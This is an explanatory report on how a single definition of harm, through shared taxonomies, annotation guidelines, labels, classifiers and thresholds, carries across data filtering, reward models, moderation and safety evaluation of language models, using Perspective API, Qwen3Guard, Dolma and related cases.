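# How one definition of harm spreads through data filtering, reward models and moderation

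## One definition of harm and its uses in building a language model

A harm classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and returns a score for how harmful it is, or a label such as safe or unsafe. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use harm classifiers to clean the text a model learns from, score its answers during training, block messages once the public can use it, and grade it in safety tests. A classifier learns what counts as harmful from examples that people or other models have labeled by following written instructions, called the annotation guideline. The guideline is based on a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with their definitions.

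A developer doesn't have to write a separate guideline for each of these uses. If the developer uses one guideline for all of them, a kind of harm that it omits can be missed in the training text, the training scores, the live product and the tests. Harmless text that it wrongly covers can also be excluded from all four.

The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it on December 31, 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61. These counts describe a research field rather than any one company's product, but they show a single definition of toxicity in use at both the start and end of model development.

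### The stages of building a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides building a language model into six stages that often overlap. Developers begin by collecting text from across the internet. They remove duplicates, and many also filter out harmful or private material.

The next step is pretraining, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it predicts a piece of text badly, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that how developers curate pretraining data greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

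Pretraining produces a base model that can continue a text, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, which developers have trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

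Developers then combine the finished model with other software, including input and output filters, and release the resulting system. After release, they monitor its performance and update it, usually by further fine-tuning, because repeating pretraining would cost too much.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety work both before and after pretraining. Beam's developers first removed sexual and similar content, along with sensitive personal data, from the pretraining corpus. From the pretrained model they then made two "teachers", one for general capability and one for safety. They gave the safety teacher its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using data about the principles the model should follow, and combined the two teachers into a single model.

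### Where a harm classifier can act

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "online" use of safety classifiers, on a live system, from "offline" use, during development. The main practical difference is that an online classifier must be fast enough not to keep the user waiting. Across these two uses, a classifier can do four jobs.

As a pretraining filter, a harm classifier removes documents from the data before the model is trained. This practice has a long history but no standard form. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted their methods for removing harmful text into eight strategies. As a reward signal, the classifier scores answers during reinforcement learning, alone or together with a reward model, and the scores are used to update the model's weights. In moderation, it screens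 users' messages and the model's answers after release. A classifier built for this purpose is called a guard model. As a judge, it grades a model's answers in an evaluation. The grades don't change the model directly, but developers rely partly on them to decide whether it needs more work.

One family of guard models can fill several of these roles. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports using Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, both as feedback in reinforcement learning and as a filter that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), by other researchers, uses the 8-billion-parameter version to judge the safety of medical models.

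### Misses, wrongful flags and thresholds

Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which text counts as harmful. Raising the threshold produces more misses (harmful text that scores below it) and fewer wrongful flags (harmless text that scores above it). How serious each error is depends on what the classifier is used for.

| Job | Effect of a miss | Effect of a wrongful flag |
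|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | The model learns from harmful text | The model never learns from harmless text |
| Reward signal | Training fails to discourage a harmful answer | Training discourages a harmless answer |
| Moderation | A harmful answer reaches the user | The user loses a harmless message or answer |
| Judge | The model looks safer than it is | The model looks less safe than it is |

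Both terms need a standard outside the classifier, and that standard can be disputed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three guard models over the same sentences from the web. Human annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guard models flagged, so by their standard most of the flags were wrongful. But the annotators were two linguistics students, who agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, and the 500 sentences they read deliberately overrepresented cases on which the systems disagreed. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to error rates on ordinary web text.

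The threshold alone can change what a classifier in effect treats as harmful. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and its loose mode counts it as safe, which works like a threshold with two settings. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that were right with the share of harmful text that the classifier caught (100 is perfect). With the same weights, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat test prompts, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test prompts. The people who labeled the two sets evidently drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

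Developers can thus set the threshold separately. For that reason, *FanarGuard* (2025), a paper on a filter for Arabic, reports results both at a fixed midpoint and at thresholds tuned for each model. But Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective often turned its scores into yes-or-no labels at ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7, and often did not report those cut-offs. Even someone who has the guideline can then find it hard to reconstruct the operational definition of harm, meaning what a classifier actually flags at a given threshold.

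### Four things that developers can reuse

"Using the same definition" can mean sharing a taxonomy, a guideline with its labels, a trained classifier or a threshold. The risks differ.

Systems that use the same taxonomy of harms will lack the same categories. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 174 categories in 17 taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, two generations of Meta's guard model, had identical lists of 14 categories. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify, none covered a child telling a chatbot that another person is hurting them. The lists do include child abuse, but as something a model must not encourage or depict. A classifier built on such a list might flag the child's message for another reason, but it would have no label for a child reporting abuse, and blocking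 the message would be the wrong response. Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages of this kind to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies contained the open, non-leading follow-up question that good practice in interviewing children calls for. This result fits their account but cannot establish that the missing category caused the replies.

Developers who share a guideline and its labels also share the annotators' decisions on thousands of doubtful cases. Two classifiers with different weights can be trained on the same decisions. The generative version of Qwen3Guard, for example, comes in three sizes, all trained to one written policy on a dataset of more than 1.19 million labeled samples. Replacing the smallest model with the largest may correct mistakes that the small one made in learning the labels, but it will not correct errors in the labels themselves.

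François and colleagues point out that a classifier used in the development pipeline will miss the same content it misses in production. They suggest using a slower, stronger model for the offline work, for instance Llama Guard 1B live and ShieldGemma 27B offline. ShieldGemma is Google's guard model and has its own, shorter policy, so this pairing changes the definition of harm as well as the model size. Pairing the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 would change only the size, since both cover the same categories.

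Reusing a trained classifier carries over its taxonomy, its labels and any accidental patterns it learned, such as reacting to a single word. If the stages also share a threshold, each borderline text gets the same decision at every stage. Varying the threshold helps only with scores near it. A harmful text that scores 0.02 will pass at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.3.

### A borderline text at each stage

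A Black user might greet friends in a post with a slur that many Black people have reclaimed, and a developer's classifier might score the post as hateful. The pretraining filter would then remove posts like it, so the model would train on fewer examples of the friendly use. In reinforcement learning, an answer that treats the greeting as friendly would get a low score, and the model would learn to avoid such answers. After release, the moderation filter would block the same greeting when a user types it. In the safety test, the judge would mark down a model that replies naturally and pass one that refuses.

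No published study follows one post through a whole pipeline, but researchers have measured parts of the path. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the communities concerned whether they would want a moderation system to report each of 300 posts containing one of three slurs, supposing that its author belonged to the group. Agreement was between 0.17 and 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so such text really is borderline. The answer also depended on who was speaking, which a classifier given only the text cannot take into account. For the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by 0.42 on average if the author was Black, and by 0.14 if not, so they were closer to the judgments about outsiders. The exact figures are imprecise because there were so few annotators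 (six for that word).

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer systems on the same posts. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Ai2, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, although its makers designed it for requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, even though its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for their personal characteristics, which a friendly greeting does not do. In this case the fault lies somewhere between the written policy and the classifier, and a developer who checked only the policy would not find it.

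Rewording a policy may not be enough either. When Chance and Chang added a line to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Accuracy on reclaimed uses rose, mostly because the model had become more lenient overall.

Not every error that two stages share comes from reusing a definition. Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that a word list used to filter pretraining data flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 and 21.5 percent. The word list and the guard model err in the same direction, although they come from different organizations and follow different definitions.

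### Why developers reuse classifiers

The most obvious reason to use Perspective was cost. It was free, while building an alternative would have meant paying for annotators, training and maintenance. It also returned a single, easily read number in about a tenth of a second, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

Labels are also scarce, especially outside English and for rarer harms. The Qwen team had too little safety data in most languages, so it machine-translated its examples into 15 more languages. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small classifier, reports that self-harm examples are sparse in public data. Pooling existing datasets is of limited help because they follow different taxonomies, and François and colleagues note that relabeling them to match can be costly.

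Another reason to use one definition is consistency. The same small classifier takes most of its categories from a public standard by MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, on the ground that verdicts under a home-made list can't be cited or compared with those of other systems. Consistency also matters within a single product, which is badly designed if its model earns rewards for answers that the output filter then blocks. But comparability also entrenches whichever tool came first. Hartmann and colleagues describe how, once Perspective was part of widely used benchmarks, researchers had reason to keep using it so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, whether or not it was the best instrument.

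### Three tests of lock-in

A definition is locked in when its errors persist across stages, the pipeline's own checks cannot detect them, and they are hard to reverse. Reusing a definition is not enough by itself to lock it in.

Persistence means that two or more stages make the same error because they rely on the same definition. If the error is failing to catch a harmful answer, it is a shared miss. Suppose two screens each miss 10 percent of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of harmful answers get past both. If both screens use the same classifier at the same threshold, the second catches nothing the first missed, so 10 percent get past both.

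A check can miss an error that it shares with the system it checks. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), a small study, used the same classifier to block content and to measure how well the blocking worked. The paper acknowledges that if the classifier consistently mislabels something, filter and metrics "will share that blind spot". In the extreme case, where the judge is identical to the output filter, the measured number of harmful outputs that get through will be zero, whatever the true number. Hartmann and colleagues make the same criticism of Perspective across a whole field, where errors became "invisible at both ends", in the filtered text and in the grades.

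A decision about what counts as harmful is much harder to reverse at some stages than at others. Changing a moderation threshold only requires changing a setting. Replacing a reward signal means repeating some post-training, and correcting a guideline means relabeling data and retraining every classifier that learned from it. Fully restoring text that a filter removed before pretraining is hardest, because it requires another pretraining run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Further training on the missing text is cheaper but may not have the same effect.

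The three conditions need not occur together. If a developer uses a crude word list only before pretraining, undoing its effects may be expensive, but an independent judge can still expose them. When a guard model also serves as the judge, its misses go undetected, but the developer can replace it without retraining the language model.

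## From a written guideline to a classifier score

Annotators apply a written guideline to examples, a rule combines their votes into one label per example, a classifier is trained on those labels, and someone picks a score threshold. Each step discards information, and a team that reuses the classifier rarely sees what was lost. Perspective API is a useful example because Jigsaw published more about it than is usual for a commercial classifier, though far from everything.

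### Jigsaw's two versions of toxicity

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* publicly defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw gave its annotators a different rule. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes instructions that covered any comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or stop sharing a view.

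Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition covers only comments that are both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the annotation scheme accepts either. A crude joke between friends is rude but won't make anyone leave, and a polite request that beginners post elsewhere might drive people away without being rude or unreasonable. Only the annotation scheme covers these comments. A developer who reads the public definition and then filters text with Perspective may therefore remove kinds of comment that the definition doesn't cover.

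The instructions also seem to have changed over time. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes an early rating scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", with a definition that required both conditions. Rieder and Skop describe a four-point scale that ended at "not toxic". Jigsaw left much of the labeling process undocumented, so outsiders can't easily tell which labels came from which wording.

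Another problem with asking whether a comment is likely to make people leave is that annotators have to predict what strangers will do. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Toxic comments may repel some readers and hold the attention of others, and a label on the text alone cannot record how different readers respond.

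### What the annotators saw and answered

Jigsaw's crowdworkers read the definition and eight examples, then rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it. Jigsaw's *Research* includes a study in which context made some posts seem more toxic and others less, and a significant subset of judgments could flip if annotators didn't see the context. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that annotators judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they had the context.

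*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives the fullest account of the annotation design. Its labels are for personal attacks on Wikipedia rather than toxicity, but both sets of labels cover the same kind of comment, and at least ten crowdworkers judged each comment. The researchers tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but the wording that produces the most agreement may not be the one that best identifies personal attacks.

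Their form also let annotators mark whether an attack was aimed at the recipient, aimed at someone else, or only reported or quoted. The study did not use these distinctions, so a user who quotes an insult to complain about it can get the same label as the user who wrote it.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Dataset creators can decide whether annotators' own opinions belong in the labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guideline. A prescriptive guideline tells annotators to apply one written standard, which is what a company needs to enforce a content policy. A descriptive guideline asks for their personal judgment, which a researcher needs in order to learn what different people find hateful. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators have not chosen between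 the two and have ended up with labels that serve neither purpose.

In an experiment to show the difference, three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and the last had only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement (again with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect) was 0.20 with the personal question, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. People who had only the short definition evidently fell back on their own views.

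Jigsaw's annotators had a definition and eight examples, so they were probably closer to the short-definition group than to the group with full guidelines. On the related task of spotting personal attacks, Wulczyn and colleagues report agreement of 0.45 on a comparable scale. Higher agreement would not have made the labels right, because annotators can agree by applying the same bad rule.

### Who the annotators are

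Where a guideline leaves gaps, annotators' ratings vary systematically with their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts, five of them anti-Black. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found those five posts, with a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Participants who thought hate speech does more harm tended to rate the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

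Participants' race affected their ratings less than their beliefs did. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and their ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly. Balancing a pool of annotators by race therefore does not balance it by attitude. For posts in African American English, more conservative participants gave higher toxicity ratings.

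Fifteen posts is a small sample. A second study by Sap and colleagues, in which six annotators rated each of 571 posts, found a similar pattern for racist beliefs but did not reproduce every association. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of other participants.

Google and Jigsaw researchers found similar effects in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which compared toxicity ratings from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group. The ratings differed significantly, and so did the performance of models trained on each pool's labels.

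Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, too few to reveal such patterns. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 chatbot conversations. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. On a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. But White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Which group is most consistent therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure can be calculated from a dataset with only one label per conversation.

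### From ten votes to one label

Suppose ten annotators vote on whether each of four comments is toxic.

| Comment | Votes for "toxic" | Majority label | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Jigsaw's widely used Wikipedia dataset contains only the majority label, recorded as 0 or 1 for toxicity according to TensorFlow's catalog. Under this scheme, comments A and B get the same label even though four people thought B was harmless, and C gets the opposite label with only two votes separating it from B.

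When annotators are divided over a comment, its label also depends partly on who happens to rate it. If 60 percent of all annotators would call a comment toxic, a random group of ten will have a toxic majority about 63 percent of the time, a tie 20 percent of the time and a harmless majority 17 percent of the time.

When groups disagree, a majority vote adopts the view of whichever group has more annotators. Black participants made up 13 percent of the larger pool that Sap and colleagues recruited, so ten annotators drawn from it would include one or two Black people on average. If those annotators recognized a phrase as friendly African American English and the others took it for an insult, the dataset would label it an insult and would not show that anyone had disagreed.

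Using the vote share as the label avoids much of this. During training, the algorithm typically penalizes a prediction *p* by −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], where *y* is the label. This penalty is smallest when *p* equals *y*, so training pushes the prediction for comment B toward 0.6 instead of toward 1, where the majority label would push both A and B.

Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on majority labels and on vote shares. For their best design, using vote shares raised the correlation between the model's ranking of comments and the annotators' from 0.59 to 0.68. It also slightly improved prediction of the majority label: the chance that the model ranked a random attack above a random harmless comment rose from 95.9 to 96.6 percent. A developer who already has the votes can get these gains without new annotation.

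### From labels to a score and a threshold

The choice of label changes what the score means. A score of 0.6 predicts that six in ten annotators would object if the classifier was trained on vote shares, but a 60 percent chance that most annotators would object if it was trained on majority labels. Neither kind of score measures severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat that few people notice.

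Scores also depend on the mix of examples in the training data. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that only 0.9 percent were attacks, too few to train a classifier well. They added comments that users had written around the time moderators blocked them for personal attacks, which raised the share of attacks in the training data to 11.7 percent, 13 times the share in the random sample.

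According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against a still more unusual mix, a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 7 in 10 comments with a score of 0.7 in such a dataset would be toxic, which is odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where 1 comment in 100 is toxic, those odds fall by a factor of 99, so a comment with the same score has only about a 2 percent chance of being toxic. Researchers who used 0.7 as a general cut-off were therefore applying very different standards on different sites.

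Jigsaw also deliberately changed the mix of training examples. An early model gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because identity words appeared so often in toxic training comments. Rieder and Skop describe how Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them as harmless examples. This lowered the scores for harmless uses of those terms without changing the definition of toxicity. It did not help with terms missing from the list.

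Later updates moved the boundary too, and Jigsaw did not announce them all. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. A developer who kept the same definition and threshold would still have ended up with a different operational definition.

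### Qwen3Guard: a written policy with labels from models

Qwen3Guard shows how some of these steps work when language models do most of the labeling. Its policy defines most of its nine categories in a sentence or two. The "unethical acts" category alone covers insults, stereotypes, hate speech, extremism and some misinformation. Because policies differ in how strict they are, the Qwen team added the "controversial" level for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application.

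The 1.19 million training samples include both human-labeled and synthetic text. To generate requests, the team gave language models example prompts and keywords for each category, such as "TNT" for explosives. It also paired unsafe requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to react to the word "make". A harm that nobody listed as a category or keyword is less likely to appear in data made this way.

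Several Qwen models then labeled the unlabeled text by vote, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data, so they closely matched the team's own judgments. The votes are probably not fully independent, though, because models from one family tend to share biases, and even a unanimous label can be wrong if every model makes the same mistake.

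The team added the "controversial" label by first splitting its data into two halves. On each half, it trained a strict model and a loose model, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, and both models labeled the other half. Text that received conflicting labels was marked controversial. The team then used a larger Qwen model to correct errors in the labels.

The idea came from a preliminary experiment in which a training set with twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones made the classifier more permissive than a balanced set did. Some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. Suppose a classifier trained on the balanced set gives a text a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 3 to 2. Doubling the safe examples halves the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent, so at a threshold of 0.5 the text is now classified as safe. This is equivalent to raising the original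 classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. Real networks follow this arithmetic only roughly. The written policy was the same for both training sets, so someone reading it could not have predicted which of the two boundaries the classifier would learn.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about how the team applied this. It says that the final procedure used extra safe examples to train the strict models, but based on the preliminary experiment, those examples should have produced the loose models. One of the two descriptions is probably a mistake.

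The label keeps some of the uncertainty that a simple majority vote would erase, but it records disagreement between two models trained on different mixes of the same data, not between people. If two communities dispute a text and both models confidently classify it as safe, it stays "safe". The procedure cannot detect that dispute, even though the text would fit the policy's description of controversial content.

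### What a one-sentence definition leaves open

Definitions in this field are usually short, and every reader has to fill in what is missing. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) studies this effect at the technology company Cisco. One example is a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Cisco's paragraph on non-violent crime mentions drugs, trafficking, smuggling and scams, but not piracy, so an annotator has to guess whether the request belongs there.

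To see how much such gaps matter, the researchers had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, under several definitions of each category. The labels differed on at most 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. A one-sentence definition apparently works fairly well for a narrow category, but not for one like non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright violations to drug manufacturing.

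Their remedy is a much longer document for each category, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. Under it, harassment requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior. It also includes worked examples and rulings on edge cases. They had to reconcile three versions of the definition: a public description, a workbook for human reviewers and a prompt inside the software. These contradicted one another on some points, as Jigsaw's public definition and annotation instructions did.

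People did not apply the long version reliably. The constitution for non-violent crime explicitly lists piracy, yet three of the four annotators who had it did not flag the request for the film, and the same happened in about 100 similar cases. Across the category, three human annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models given the same document disagreed on 84. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines make human annotators agree more, but people seem unable to make full use of guidelines that run to several hundred lines per category.

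Agreement between models improved more on real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 24 conversations per 1,000 under the paragraph definition, but in only 1 per 1,000 under the constitution. Berlin and Swanda attribute the change to explicit exclusions, for example for fiction and for hostility toward an AI. Some of it may come from flagging less, since the harassment constitution limits flags to unambiguous cases and two models that flag very little will rarely disagree.

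Precise rules can also lead to specific errors. The first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65 percent of harassment when judged against human labels on HarmBench. Of the 26 misses, 17 were requests to make up defamatory claims about named politicians. Revisions reduced the miss rate to 48 percent. The hate speech constitution covered the glorification of hate but did not address genocide denial.

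Such gaps would also appear in Cisco's tests, because the company generates its test suites from the same constitution as its classification prompts, labeling guidelines and customer documentation. Correcting a ruling in the constitution corrects all four at once.

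## Documented reuse of labels and classifiers

Reuse can happen within a single model or between separate teams. Even if each team's pipeline uses a shared definition only once, a developer who checks a result against another team's classifier may get the same wrong answer. In the documented cases, developers reuse pretraining filters across models or teams, while reuse within a single project occurs in post-training.

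Open projects supply most of the evidence about pretraining. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from Ai2, the institute behind WildGuard. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a later corpus of openly licensed text that uses Dolma's filters. The chip maker NVIDIA also develops language models. Its paper *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing pretraining data, and its report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) covers the post-training of a recent model.

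| Case | What developers reused | Where they used it | Extent of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Jigsaw's comment labels | Pretraining filter | Across organizations |
| Common Pile | Dolma's two trained classifiers | Pretraining filter | Across organizations |
| NVIDIA's pretraining study | Jigsaw's labels and Perspective itself | Filtering and sampling of pretraining text | Across organizations |
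| gpt-oss | GPT-4o's filters | Pretraining filter | Across one company's models |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | One taxonomy and its labels | Reward signal, moderation and evaluation | Within one project |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | A safety dataset and one or more unnamed classifiers | Fine-tuning and reward-model training | Within one model |
| Nemotron 3 Super | The same safety dataset and an unnamed classifier | Fine-tuning and, through the prompts, reinforcement learning | Within one model and across two |
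| GLiGuard | WildGuard's labels | Moderation | Across organizations |

### Jigsaw's labels in Dolma and the Common Pile

Jigsaw's 2017 dataset of Wikipedia comments has six tags: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate. A comment can have several tags or none. Soldaini and colleagues regrouped the tags to train two classifiers, called "hate" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). They used FastText, a simple method that is fast enough to run on billions of web pages.

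| Jigsaw's tags on a comment | Label for the "hate" classifier | Label for the "NSFW" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harmless | Harmless |
| Obscene only | Harmless | Harmful |
| Insult only | Harmful | Harmless |
| Toxic only | Harmful | Harmless |
| Identity hate only | Harmful | Harmless |
| Toxic and obscene | Harmful | Harmful |

Only the identity hate tag matches the usual meaning of hate speech, which is attacking people for the group they belong to. The "hate" classifier also learned from ordinary insults and from every comment tagged toxic, and Jigsaw's instructions let annotators call a comment toxic just for being rude. The classifier therefore probably treats much more than hate speech as hate. Soldaini and colleagues point out that the "NSFW" classifier catches toxic text on sexual or obscene topics, not sexual content in general.

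Jigsaw's annotators had judged whole comments, but Ai2 ran the classifiers on single sentences from web pages and deleted any sentence that scored above the threshold. If a page quoted an insult in order to criticize it, this filter could delete the quotation and leave the criticism.

To choose the threshold for Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on text filtered at 0.4 and at 0.0004. The higher threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text, and the lower one 29.1 to 34.9 percent. Models trained with the lower threshold generally did better on benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. Ai2 nevertheless chose 0.4, because its filters overlapped very little and together removed so much text that a stricter setting would have left the corpus too small. The benchmarks did not measure how often the filter missed harmful text or flagged harmless text, so they cannot show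 which threshold better matched anyone's idea of harm.

Ai2 checked the toxicity filter for bias against varieties of English by comparing the share of Reddit comments it flagged in forums about different countries. The shares for any two places differed by less than 5 percent at every threshold, which Soldaini and colleagues read as little or no bias. That conclusion assumes that the forums are equally toxic. The test also could not detect a bias against African American English, because it compared countries and comments in that dialect would be mixed in with other American comments.

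Human decisions about harm also shaped Dolma's Reddit text. Ai2 dropped posts that moderators had removed, along with everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or marked as adult. Moderators enforce their own forum's rules, which may forbid off-topic posts as well as abuse. Ai2 then trained its OLMo models on the corpus, so moderators' decisions to keep a forum in order also helped determine what those models could learn.

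The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates and books published before 1929. Kandpal and colleagues prepared it with Dolma's public software, using steps that varied by source, and applied the same pair of toxicity classifiers. Ai2 had reused only Jigsaw's labels, so it could regroup them before training those classifiers. By reusing the classifiers, Kandpal and colleagues also adopted Ai2's grouping.

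The project mainly aimed to show that openly licensed text is enough to train a good model. Kandpal and colleagues examined the licensing of each source and even trained a new tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so that the whole pipeline would rest on open data. Toxicity was a side issue, and the software they used already included the existing classifiers. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on the filtered text. Judgments that crowdworkers had made about Wikipedia comments some eight years earlier therefore helped determine which text these models were trained on. Anyone who builds a later corpus with the same software can adopt the filters just as easily.

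### NVIDIA's substitute for Perspective

Parmar and colleagues wanted a toxicity score for every document in more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Perspective limits how many requests a user can send, so scoring billions of documents with it was impractical. They instead trained their own classifier on 320,000 examples from two public Jigsaw datasets, with the stated aim of reproducing Perspective's performance.

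The new classifier largely matched Perspective. Their scores had a correlation of 0.8 on 50,000 web documents. Parmar and colleagues also had people label 500 documents. On these, the new classifier ranked a random toxic document above a random harmless one 83 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Perspective. In a sample of that size, the difference could be due to chance.

The classifiers agree partly because they share labels and partly because any two competent classifiers will agree about blatant abuse. The result still shows that a developer can stop using Perspective and keep most of its judgments. Its definition of toxicity will therefore outlast Perspective's closure at the end of 2026, because Jigsaw's labels remain in circulation and anyone can train a replacement on them.

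Parmar and colleagues also used Perspective directly on a smaller source, removing Reddit conversations with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. One of their experiments could therefore combine text filtered by Perspective with text scored by a classifier that imitates it.

A definition of harm also entered their data through a separate classifier they built for text quality. In the annotation guideline, they instructed annotators to mark a document as low quality if it contained pornography, profanity or "toxic content of any kind", without defining "toxic". A developer who used only the quality classifier would still be filtering partly by harm, but a reader who searched the documentation for a toxicity filter would not find one.

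Parmar and colleagues grouped web text by toxicity or by quality and used the groups to set how often each kind of text appeared in a model's training data. Grouping by toxicity lowered average benchmark accuracy from 56.8 percent to between 53.6 and 55.0 percent, while grouping by quality raised it to between 57.2 and 57.9 percent. They suggest that filtering by toxicity can remove good documents, because many well-written news reports on war and protests fall into a subject area with high toxicity scores. Toxicity scores helped by less than one percentage point when combined with quality scores to choose examples that guided the selection of other text.

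### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Soldaini and colleagues also collected what commercial developers had published about their pretraining data. For PaLM 2, Google used Perspective to identify toxic text but did not give the threshold or say whether it scored sentences or whole documents. For GPT-4, OpenAI used word lists and custom classifiers to remove documents that violated its usage policies, including erotic content. OpenAI based the classifiers on a method it had published for content moderation.

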